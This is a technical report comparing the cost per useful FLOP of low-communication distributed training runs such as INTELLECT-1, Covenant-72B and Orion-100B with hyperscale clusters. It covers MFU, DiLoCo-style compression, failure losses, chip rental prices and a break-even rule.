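# What a useful FLOP costs in distributed training and in hyperscale clusters

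## What a useful FLOP is and how its cost is counted

Distributed training means training one AI model on machines at separate sites, which exchange their results over long-distance links. The usual alternative is a hyperscale cluster, where a single operator runs tens of thousands of AI chips or more on one site, connected by very fast links. Training involves the same work in both cases. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. They compare the model's predictions with the actual text and adjust the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and graphics processors (GPUs) do most of it.

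Two groups pursue distributed training, for different reasons. The largest AI companies struggle to get enough electricity to one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the biggest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A number of start-ups want to pool machines from many owners so that people without a hyperscale cluster can build large models. Their runs are still small. The largest used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading models of the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Some start-ups also expect to train models for less money, because they can use chips that rent for less. Whether cheaper chips make training cheaper depends on how much of their computation improves the model.

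### Peak speed, the factor of six, and utilization

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and FLOP/s is the rate at which the chip performs them. A chip's peak speed is the rate it would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists peak speeds of 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 chip and 989.4 trillion for its successor, the H100, both for 16-bit numbers. The peak depends on the number format because chips process less precise numbers faster.

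How many FLOP a training run needs follows from a short count by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

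training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out a part of the work that grows with the length of the text, though this part is usually small. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, only the parameters used count. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model from the company Reflection that has 501.3 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them per token, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its main phase. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that phase, and the omitted part would add about 2%.

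Model FLOP utilization (MFU) connects this count with the peak speed. It is the share of a chip's peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

A model with 10 billion parameters needs 60 billion FLOP per token. An H100 that trains it at 6,600 tokens per second therefore has an MFU of 40%. Software often recomputes some intermediate results to save memory, but this does not raise MFU because the formula uses the number of tokens processed, not the number of operations executed.

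MFU does not measure how effectively the arithmetic improves the model. A useful FLOP is one that improves the model as much as one FLOP of well-run training in a single cluster would. A distributed run can keep its chips busy and still produce fewer useful FLOP than it executes.

### How one cluster trains, and how separate sites do

In a single cluster, thousands of chips work on each training step together. The cluster holds several full copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over many chips because the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Each replica processes its own share of the current batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of the changes that would improve its predictions. The chips then average the gradients over the network, apply the same update everywhere, and start the next step. This requires very fast links. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300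 chips, with 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each chip inside a rack and 400 gigabits per second between racks, and its engineers kept the heaviest exchanges inside the racks. Even so, MFU averaged 18%, and only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that survived into the final model. Failures, restarts and repeated work took most of the rest. Multiplying the two figures gives about 14% of the theoretical peak, and the FLOP count above gives 13%. A fair comparison has to include these losses in hyperscale clusters.

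Sites on the ordinary internet cannot exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, several thousand times slower than Beam's links between racks. Low-communication training gets around this by letting replicas train alone for long stretches. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes the best-known method, which uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, each site starts from the same parameters θ and takes H ordinary training steps on its own data to reach its own parameters θᵢ. In the outer loop, the sites average the differences θ − θᵢ and use the average, with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update θ. Every site then starts the next round from the updated θ. With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often than if they exchanged gradients at every step. Later systems also compress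 the differences, either by rounding them heavily or by sending only the largest ones and saving the rest for a later round.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer the replicas train apart, the less their averaged update resembles the one that tightly synchronized training would have produced. Because of this drift, the merged model needs more computation to reach the same quality.

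DiLoCo in its basic form also requires every site to hold a full replica of the model. Some projects instead split the replica across sites, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. This lets much smaller machines take part, but they have to communicate within every training step, and the method depends on heavily compressing what they send.

### Three arrangements under one name

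Kryś and colleagues found that policy debates often conflate "distributed" and "decentralized" training. They proposed keeping "distributed" for runs with a central coordinator and "decentralised" for runs on community machines without one. They say no project has yet eliminated central coordination entirely, so it is easier to define decentralized training by who owns the machines. Distributed training, in the broad sense, covers any run across separate sites. Decentralized training is the subset in which the machines belong to many independent owners. Three arrangements need separate treatment when counting costs.

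In one arrangement, a single company links its own data centres. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the dedicated long-distance network the company has built between its Fairwater sites, and a manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* speaks of "a network of sites supporting that one job". The links can be more modest. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In this arrangement the company trusts every machine and itself pays for the chips, buildings and network.

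A project that uses pooled servers combines data-centre chips from several providers. It rents the chips or gets them from sponsors and paid participants. Each participant's machine, or group of machines at one site, is a node. The nodes are linked by ordinary internet connections, and if anyone may join, the project has to check the work it receives.

Most people picture distributed training as running on home computers. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The owners have already bought their cards, perhaps for games, so the relevant price may be only the marginal cost of one more hour of use, which is mostly electricity and wear.

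Evidence from one arrangement needs adjustment before it applies to another. For example, Google's ability to train a model across four of its own regions is weak evidence of what a crowd of strangers would pay for the same result.

Most of the published evidence on pooled servers comes from three runs:

| Run | Maker | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP by the 6× rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
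| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | October–November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

The reports on them are *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and *Orion-100B* (Cruz). Orion-100B has the most parameters but by far the least training. Macrocosmos stopped training it after 1.1 billion tokens because of cost, having used about a ninetieth of the computation in INTELLECT-1. The run can show how fast such a system runs, but it gives little evidence of how good the resulting model is.

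### The cost formula

Suppose someone pays for one chip for one hour. At peak speed the chip would perform 3,600 × peak FLOP/s operations in that time. Four fractions stand between this number and the useful FLOP. MFU is the first. The computing share is the part of the paid time in which the chips train instead of waiting for synchronization. The accepted share is the part of the completed work that the project actually merges into the model. The quality ratio is the computation a single cluster needs for a given model quality, divided by what the distributed run needs; it equals 1 for a well-run cluster by definition. This gives:

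**cost per useful FLOP = hourly chip price ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × MFU × computing share × accepted share × quality ratio) + shared overheads per useful FLOP**

Shared overheads are the run's costs other than chip time, such as storage, coordinating servers and the machines that check contributions. Some networks pay their suppliers through token emission, which means issuing new cryptocurrency tokens, unrelated to the tokens of text a model processes. The chip price should include these payments at their market value, even if the project spends no cash.

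A single FLOP costs too little to be a convenient unit, so this report prices 10^18 FLOP at a time. An H100 running at 40% MFU performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP in an hour. At an illustrative price of $2 per hour, and with no other losses, 10^18 useful FLOP cost about $1.40.

If the same chip at the same price works in a distributed run with a computing share of 0.8, an accepted share of 0.7 and a quality ratio of 0.67, the product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.375, and the cost rises to about $3.74.

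Each of these fractions is realistic on its own. INTELLECT-1 had a computing share of 83% when its nodes spanned three continents. Covenant-72B merged the work of an average of 16.9 of its 24.4 active participants per round, an accepted share of 0.69 (part of the surplus was a deliberate reserve against dropouts). The quality ratio comes from Epoch AI's reading of DiLoCo experiments, in which going from one node to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. No single run combined all three, so 0.375 is an example rather than a measurement.

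The formula counts the same loss twice if it is applied to an MFU that already accounts for waiting time. Jaghouar and colleagues report an MFU for INTELLECT-1 of 43.3% without communication and 36.0% in the worldwide setting. The second figure is the first multiplied by the computing share of 83%, so it already includes the loss from waiting. Cruz's average of 30.8% for Orion-100B covers only the training phases and leaves out synchronization. Multiplying it by the computing share of 81.8% gives about 25%, which is comparable to INTELLECT-1's 36.0%.

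### The break-even rule

The distributed run is the cheaper one when its cost per useful FLOP is lower than the cluster's. If both use the same chip at the same MFU, and overheads are left aside, most of the formula cancels and a simple condition remains:

**distributed chip price ÷ cluster chip price < computing share × accepted share × quality ratio**

With the numbers above, a distributed chip-hour has to cost less than 38% of a cluster chip-hour, or about 75 cents if the cluster's costs $2. The mildest of the three losses would alone require a discount of only 20%, but the losses multiply, so the discount needed is more than 60%. Reducing any one of them would raise the threshold. For example, a computing share of 0.95 instead of 0.8 would raise it from 38% to 45%.

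Two corrections can change the threshold substantially. One is to divide the right-hand side by the share of the cluster's time that produces lasting progress. For Beam's cluster that share was 77%, which would raise the threshold from 38% to 49%. Over the last fifth of Beam's training steps, after its engineers had fixed a number of faults, the share was 92%, which would put the threshold at 41%. This correction is fair only if the distributed run's figures include its own crashes and restarts, which they often do not.

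The other correction is for the type of chip, and it usually works against the distributed run because cheap chips tend to be old. An A100 has 32% of the peak speed of an H100. With equal MFU and the same three losses, an hour on a distributed A100 would have to cost less than 12% of an hour on a clustered H100 for its useful FLOPs to be cheaper. Hourly rents for different chips therefore have to be divided by the computation each chip can do in an hour before they show which training is cheaper.

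### Why the costs need reconstructing

Most of the figures needed to apply the rule to real projects are missing. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed efforts to train models on decentralized hardware and found that the projects "do not typically report total cost metrics". It called for end-to-end comparisons, in dollars, between decentralized and centralized runs.

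The networks do advertise the price of a chip-hour, but Allen and colleagues warn that this can mislead. They cite the rental networks Theta, which promised savings of 50–70%, and Akash, which reported savings of 70–85% relative to Amazon's cloud service. The example above needs a discount of about 62% to break even, which is within Theta's range and below Akash's. But Amazon's rental price includes its profit margin. A company that owns a hyperscale cluster pays less than that for its chips, so the same offers are a smaller discount relative to its costs.

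Most comparisons therefore have to start from what the projects publish, such as chip types, run times, utilization and numbers of participants, and add market rents from other sources. The quality ratio is the hardest part to determine, because it requires a second run in a single cluster with the same model and data, and few projects pay for one. Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with centrally trained models of similar size, but those models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the benchmark scores do not give a quality ratio.

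## What training costs in a hyperscale cluster

The break-even rule compares two prices for a chip-hour, and the cluster's price depends on whether the cluster is owned or rented. An owner pays for hardware, buildings and power, while a renter pays the market price, which in late 2026 is roughly two to four times an owner's cost for recent Nvidia chips.

### What an owner pays

Cloud companies don't publish the full cost of a chip-hour, so this section estimates it from its components. The main inputs come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which prices a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster of GB200 racks. Each rack holds 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100 generation. Epoch estimates that a rack costs about $3 million and a data centre costs about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment. Per chip, that comes to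 about $41,700 for the servers and $24,500 for the building.

The other inputs are assumptions. The owner writes off the hardware over five years and the building over 15, needs a 10% yearly return on the money invested in them, and never leaves the chips idle. The network between racks adds 23% to the price of the servers, the factor that Ben Cottier and colleagues used in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the roughly 8 cents that US industrial customers paid on average in 2024. A hundred engineers at $200,000 a year each look after 50,000 chips. Failures add 6%, the figure that Nanos, Shan and Cheang calculate for a good provider in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (2026).

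| Item | Dollars per chip-hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | 0.95 | 41% |
| Network between racks | 0.22 | 9% |
| Building | 0.19 | 8% |
| Return on capital | 0.55 | 24% |
| Electricity for computing equipment | 0.18 | 8% |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | 0.06 | 3% |
| Operating staff | 0.05 | 2% |
| Time lost to failures | 0.14 | 6% |
| **Total** | **2.34** | |

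The table leaves out storage, taxes and the salaries of the researchers who design the model. Those salaries are about the same wherever the chips are.

Purchases and the cost of the capital tied up in them make up more than 80% of the total. Electricity, including cooling, makes up 11%, so free power would lower the total by only 26 cents. Cottier and colleagues found a similar pattern for earlier models. In their estimates, which do include research staff, energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model and the cluster network 9–13%.

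The cooling estimate is probably too high. Epoch assigns 7.5 of the 10 gigawatts to computing equipment, which leaves 2.5 gigawatts for everything else, an overhead of about 33%. A data centre needs about that much in reserve for its hottest days, but its average overhead over a year can be much lower. Google reports about 9% across its own sites.

The hardware's lifetime matters far more. If the chips were worthless after three years instead of five, the total would rise from $2.34 to about $3.20. So far, old chips have kept their value better than that. H100s went on sale in 2022, and they rented for more in the spring of 2026 than in the previous autumn.

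A cluster ordered today would also cost more than the table shows, because Epoch's prices date from 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, demand for AI has since pushed up the prices of memory, fibre-optic cables, data-centre space and gas turbines. Borrowing costs are rising too.

### What renters pay in late 2026

The H100 has the best-documented rental market. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the average hourly price across cloud providers fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. It then stayed close to $2.80 until the spring of 2026, while the typical hourly price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips available on demand, without a contract, sold out in February 2026.

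In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, stood at $2.74 per H100-hour. The median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The largest clouds charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time at Amazon and $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. The low end is $1.49 on Vast.ai, a marketplace where many owners rent out their machines.

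Prices for the B200, the Blackwell chip in ordinary servers, are much less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 an hour on November 28, and $10.85 for the B300, a later version. But SemiAnalysis's index had the B200 at $3.68 in the spring. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that another data company, Silicon Data, found that B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November. If $3.68 was still about right in May, the November price would be about $4.70, or about half the implied figure.

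Part of the gap may come from the difference between asking prices and what large customers pay. In one scenario, Nanos and colleagues assume that a large cloud company takes 75% off its on-demand list price for a 2,048-chip cluster. Using August 2025 prices, they put the B200 at $3.10 an hour from that company and $2.40 from neoclouds. The neocloud price is close to the owner's cost in the table, about $2.20 before failures. Competition had apparently left little profit by then, and most of the price increase since reflects scarcity.

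*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that GPU rents had risen over the year even as the prices AI companies charge their users plunged. But the scarcity may be easing. By late November, sellers of Nvidia servers were struggling with a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres around Memphis, cut its Blackwell price from $15.50 to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A renter who signs a two-year contract now could be overpaying within months.

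High rents also raise costs for owners, because a company that trains on its own chips gives up the income from renting them out. In a shortage, the training therefore costs it more than the $2.34 in the table. The owner's cost is the better guide for a company deciding what to build over the next few years, while the market price is more useful to a start-up that needs chips this month.

The total cost of a cluster also depends on more than the hourly price. Nanos and colleagues calculate the cost of 5,184 GB300 chips rented for three years at $4 per chip-hour from each of three kinds of provider. A typical large cloud company costs 10% more than a good neocloud, mainly because of support fees and a month of paid time spent tuning the network. A weaker neocloud costs 15% more, mainly because of lost time.

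### How much time failures cost

One broken part can stop a whole training job because the chips in a cluster train in step. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. The run still made progress more than 90% of the time.

The failure rate per chip is low, at about one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours. But chip-hours add up faster in a larger run, so at the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

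The price of an interruption depends on how the run recovers. Most runs save a checkpoint, a copy of the complete state of training, at regular intervals. After a failure they go back to the latest one and repeat the work since then, which on average is half an interval's worth. If spare machines are ready, the calculation by Nanos and colleagues amounts to:

chip-hours lost per failure = chips in the job × (time to notice the failure + half the checkpoint interval + time to restart) + chips in the failed group × repair time

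Their good provider has one failure per 25,000 chip-hours, so a cluster of 5,184 chips has about five failures a day. Suppose a job on 4,096 of these chips saves a checkpoint every hour, and it takes 15 minutes to notice a failure and 10 to restart. Each failure then wastes 55 minutes on average, including 30 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint, and the job loses about 15% of its time.

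Newer software avoids most of this by moving a failing machine's work to a spare without going back to a checkpoint. With such software, Nanos and colleagues estimate the loss at 6.1%, including 32 chips kept idle as spares. For the weaker neocloud, which has more failures and responds more slowly, they estimate 20.9%. These results depend on failure rates they assumed from interviews and their own tests. The rate they assumed for the good provider is twice what Meta measured.

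In Beam's more recent measurement, the overall share was 77%, well below Meta's figure, although it reached 92% near the end. A cluster can thus reduce its loss to roughly 6% once its engineers have removed the early faults, but a new cluster may do a lot worse.

Small jobs lose little to failures. Nanos and colleagues model a cluster running many separate jobs of 64 chips each and find that they lose less than 1% to failures, even at the weaker provider. Distributed training could benefit in the same way, since a failure at one site need not stop the others, but this can save only about 6% compared with a well-run cluster.

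### The price of 10^18 useful FLOP

An MFU of 40% is reasonable for a well-tuned run on H100s but optimistic for Blackwell chips, since Beam averaged 18%. Nvidia specifies a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers on a B200 and 2.5 × 10^15 on a GB200 chip, compared with just under 10^15 on an H100. The table applies 40% to all of these chips. It also adds 6% to the rents for failures, because only the owner's cost already includes them.

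| Chip and type of price | Dollars per chip-hour | Dollars per 10^18 useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, owner's cost | 2.34 | 0.65 |
| B200, low estimate of rent | 4.70 | 1.54 |
| B200, implied rent | 9.52 | 3.12 |
| H100, neocloud transactions | 2.74 | 2.04 |
| H100, median advertised rent | 3.53 | 2.63 |
| H100, prepaid at Amazon | 5.97 | 4.45 |

If the MFU is only half as high, each cost in the last column doubles.

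Real runs tend to cost more than the owner's figure of 65 cents per 10^18 FLOP. The standard example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2024 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for export to China. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.6 million. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of $1.70 per 10^18. This excludes the research and experiments before the final run. At the H100 rent of October 2026, the same run would cost about $2.30 per 10^18.

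Beam is a good comparison because its main training phase took almost exactly as much computation as DeepSeek's. Reflection used 3.2 million chip-hours, about 16% more than DeepSeek, even though each of Reflection's chips had more than twice the peak speed at 16 bits. One reason is that DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The others are Beam's low MFU and the time it lost to failures.

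The price Reflection paid for its chips is not public. At $4 an hour, the price that Nanos and colleagues assume for GB300s, Beam's main phase would have cost $12.9 million, or $3.90 per 10^18 FLOP. At an owner's cost of $2.20 an hour, 10^18 FLOP would have cost about $2.10, and at the B300's implied rent in late November, more than $10. These figures omit the extra 6% for failures because the chip-hours already include the lost time. For a run of this size, buying power and timing can change the cost by a factor of five.

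To undercut a hyperscale owner, a distributed project therefore has to get well below $2 per 10^18 useful FLOP, and possibly below $1 if the owner's cluster runs smoothly. A project that would otherwise rent H100s has an easier target of $2 to $2.60.

### How much a developer could save on the network

Distributed training doesn't need the expensive network that connects thousands of chips on one site, and leaving it out is the most direct way to save money. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the cost of servers by 1.23 to get the cost of the complete cluster, so leaving out the network saves at most 0.23/1.23, or 19%, of the hardware's purchase price. Owners also pay for buildings, power and staff, so for the GB200 cluster above the saving is about 13% of the hourly cost, which includes the return on the money invested in the network.

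The factor comes from older clusters and may be too high for new ones. Epoch AI prices a 51.2-terabit-per-second switch, which supports 128 connections of 400 gigabits per second, at $20,000. In a three-level network that lets every chip communicate at full speed, each chip uses five switch connections, which cost about $780, or 2% of the chip's share of the rack price. The true figure must be higher, because optical transceivers and cables are also expensive and some GB300 clusters use links twice as fast. But the price of a modern rack already includes the fast links among its 72 chips, so 19% still looks like a safe upper limit.

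Few developers could save the full amount. With DiLoCo, each site still needs fast links between the chips that hold its replica, so developers save only on the part of the network that connects the replicas.

Slower links also reduce training speed, even inside one building. Nanos and colleagues tested TorchFT, a program that keeps a run going when machines fail. It sends exchanges between replicas over the cluster's ordinary network instead of the fast one, and comparable jobs ran more than 10% slower. That slowdown alone cancels most of a 13% saving. Low-communication methods would lose less time but usually need extra computation.

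By the break-even rule, a chip-hour that is 19% cheaper pays off only if the product of the computing share, accepted share and quality ratio is more than 0.81. For a 13% saving, the product must exceed 0.87. At INTELLECT-1's computing share of 0.83, waiting alone would more than cancel the smaller saving and cancel nearly all of the larger one. Going without fast links doesn't save enough to cover a distributed run's losses, so the run also needs chips at below-normal prices.

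## Time lost to slow connections

Without fast links between sites, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Low-communication methods can cut this loss to a few per cent, at least over good connections. But a chip that rarely waits can still compute slowly, and this can waste more time than waiting does.

### Why ordinary training fails over a home connection

In ordinary training, the replicas average their gradients after every step. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, typically stored in 32 bits, so the gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model like INTELLECT-1 takes up 320 gigabits, or 40 gigabytes. Averaging it over a network roughly doubles the traffic, because each machine first passes on contributions to the sum and then passes on the result:

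time per exchange ≈ 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ upload speed

At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes about three hours. The nodes in INTELLECT-1, with eight H100s each, needed 23 seconds to compute a step. If they had made an exchange at that speed after every step, they would have spent 99.8% of their time waiting, and the run's roughly 93,000 steps would have taken more than 30 years. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters, Epoch AI calculates that each exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. With a ten-minute wait after every step, the model could have at most 600 million parameters.

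To keep waiting down to 10% of the time, INTELLECT-1's nodes would have had to finish each exchange in 2.5 seconds. That takes about 250 gigabits per second, a speed normally found only inside data centres, so a better internet connection does not solve the problem.

The loss enters the cost formula through the computing share:

**computing share = compute time ÷ (compute time + exposed communication time)**

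Communication is exposed when the chips sit idle until it finishes. A project can raise the share of time its chips spend computing by communicating less often, sending less data, or sending data while the chips keep working.

### How to cut the traffic

DiLoCo reduces how often the nodes communicate. INTELLECT-1's nodes took 100 local steps between exchanges, which amounted to 38 minutes of computing. Over home connections, an exchange at full precision would take three hours, so the nodes would spend only 18% of their time computing. With 500 local steps, that share would rise to just over half, but the replicas would drift further apart.

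Nodes can also reduce traffic by sending coarser numbers. Jaghouar and colleagues rounded each number to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. They spread the levels over six standard deviations on either side of the mean, so that a few extreme values would not use up most of the precision. The nodes rounded numbers only for sending and added them at full precision, because otherwise the rounding errors would have built up as the sum passed from node to node. Together with the 100 local steps, the rounding cut traffic by a factor of 400.

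Most of the changes in an update are small, so a node can also send only the largest ones. Lidin and colleagues did this for Covenant-72B with a method called SparseLoCo. They divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is 146 times less. The update for the 72-billion-parameter model shrinks from 291 gigabytes to about 2, and a home connection could upload it in four and a half minutes instead of almost 11 hours.

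Simply discarding the other 98% of the changes would lose a lot of information. SparseLoCo therefore uses error feedback, in which each node keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next update:

sent = compressed version of (0.95 × leftover + new change)

new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + new change − sent

A parameter that moves by the same small amount every round can build up a leftover of almost 20 times that amount, which eventually becomes large enough to send. The factor of 0.95 is there to make old leftovers fade, since they come from an earlier state of the model.

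Sparse updates have a disadvantage when many nodes take part. Each node in Covenant-72B downloads every other contributor's compressed update, so its download traffic grows with the number of contributors. With the averaging method in INTELLECT-1, the traffic per node stays about the same however many nodes there are.

Finally, nodes can communicate in the background. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that divides the parameters into groups and synchronizes one group at a time while training continues. It also rounds the numbers it sends to 4 bits. If the transfer takes no longer than the computation, the nodes spend almost no time waiting. However, each replica receives the others' changes late. In tests with models of up to 1 billion parameters, the quality was usually slightly below that of ordinary training. The paper's figures for the share of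 time spent computing with a 100-billion-parameter model come from simulations, not real training runs.

The table applies these methods to a 10-billion-parameter model on nodes as fast as INTELLECT-1's, but with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The last row assumes 14 nodes that download at 200 megabits per second.

| Method | Time per exchange | Computing share |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32-bit numbers | 178 minutes | 0.2% |
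| Exchange after 100 steps, 32-bit numbers | 178 minutes | 18% |
| Exchange after 100 steps, 8-bit numbers | 44 minutes | 46% |
| The same, with as much overlap as possible | 44 minutes | 86% |
| Exchange after 100 steps, SparseLoCo compression, no overlap | 3 minutes | 93% |

No single method is enough on a home connection, but combining two or three reduces the loss enough that a moderate discount on chips could cover it. Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the size of distributed runs soon. It estimated that 4-bit numbers and sparse updates would have let INTELLECT-1's nodes train a model eight times larger over the same connections, and that overlap could roughly double the size again. Nobody has yet tested all of these methods together at that scale.

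### What three runs measured

INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B all published how long their nodes computed and how long they communicated.

| Run | Computing per round | Communication per round | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100.2 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 81.8% |

Lidin and colleagues cite 8.3 minutes as the average exchange time for INTELLECT-1 at its largest, with about 14 nodes. The median in the original report is slightly shorter, at 469 seconds, which gives the 83% computing share used in the earlier examples. Distance made a large difference. When all the nodes were in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds and the computing share was 95.7%. With nodes in both the United States and Europe, the share was 85.6%.

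The nodes of INTELLECT-1 passed data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. The median worldwide exchange works out to an effective speed of about 340 megabits per second, although Jaghouar and colleagues put the available bandwidth at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. They kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to avoid slow ones, but fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. They also found that the private network they had set up between the nodes was slower than ordinary internet connections, especially between continents, so part of the 17% loss was due to their software.

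Covenant-72B's 70 seconds is the best result of the three, and the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. However, the time is hard to reconcile with the connection limits that Lidin and colleagues report, which were 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At these speeds, a node would need more than two minutes to upload its 2-gigabyte update and about ten more to download the updates of 19 others, which would put the computing share at about 62%. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. The reported computing share of 94.5% is therefore good evidence of what SparseLoCo can do between well-connected servers, but weaker evidence that ordinary connections are enough.

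Orion-100B synchronized about every 10 local steps and did not compress its updates. With 100 steps, the same 22 minutes of synchronization would follow about 1,000 minutes of computing, and the share of time spent computing would rise to 97.8%. Cruz expects no loss of quality from this change, but the run did not test it.

### How a high computing share can hide a low MFU

The computing share measures how much of the time chips are working, but not how fast they work, so slower computation raises it. If INTELLECT-1's chips had run at half their actual speed, computation for the 100 steps would have taken 76 minutes instead of 38. With the same 8.3 minutes of communication, the computing share would have risen from 82% to 90%, even though the run would have trained on far fewer tokens per hour.

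Covenant-72B shows why this matters. Its report gives no MFU, but the published settings are enough for an estimate. In each round, a node took 30 steps with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step:

tokens per round = 192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 11.8 million

FLOP per round = 6 × 72.7 billion × 11.8 million ≈ 5.15 × 10^18

FLOP at peak speed = 8 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 1,200 seconds ≈ 2.16 × 10^19

MFU ≈ 5.15 × 10^18 ÷ 2.16 × 10^19 ≈ 24%

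The estimate assumes that each node had exactly eight B200s, the required minimum, and uses Nvidia's peak figure for 16-bit arithmetic without the shortcut for matrices that contain many zeros. It also counts the full 20 minutes as computing time. If nodes finished early and waited for the round to end, their chips ran at more than 24% of peak while computing, but the idle minutes still cost money. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token omits little of the computation here because the sequences are short.

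The total number of tokens offers a rough check. At these settings, an average of 16.9 contributing nodes would have processed 1.23 trillion tokens over about 6,190 rounds, but the model trained on about 1.1 trillion. The nodes may have processed somewhat less than the settings suggest, in which case the MFU was closer to 21%.

| Run | Chips | MFU while computing | MFU including synchronization |
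|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | H100 | 43.3% | 36.0% |
| Orion-100B | A100 | 30.8% | about 25% |
| Covenant-72B | B200 | about 24% | about 22% |

Covenant-72B has the highest computing share but the lowest MFU. Its B200s have a much higher peak speed than the other chips, so each still did about 500 trillion operations per second counted as useful, with synchronization time included. The equivalent figures are about 360 trillion for each H100 in INTELLECT-1 and 80 trillion for each A100 in Orion-100B. But a B200 also costs more per hour, and buyers pay for its peak speed whether or not their software can reach it.

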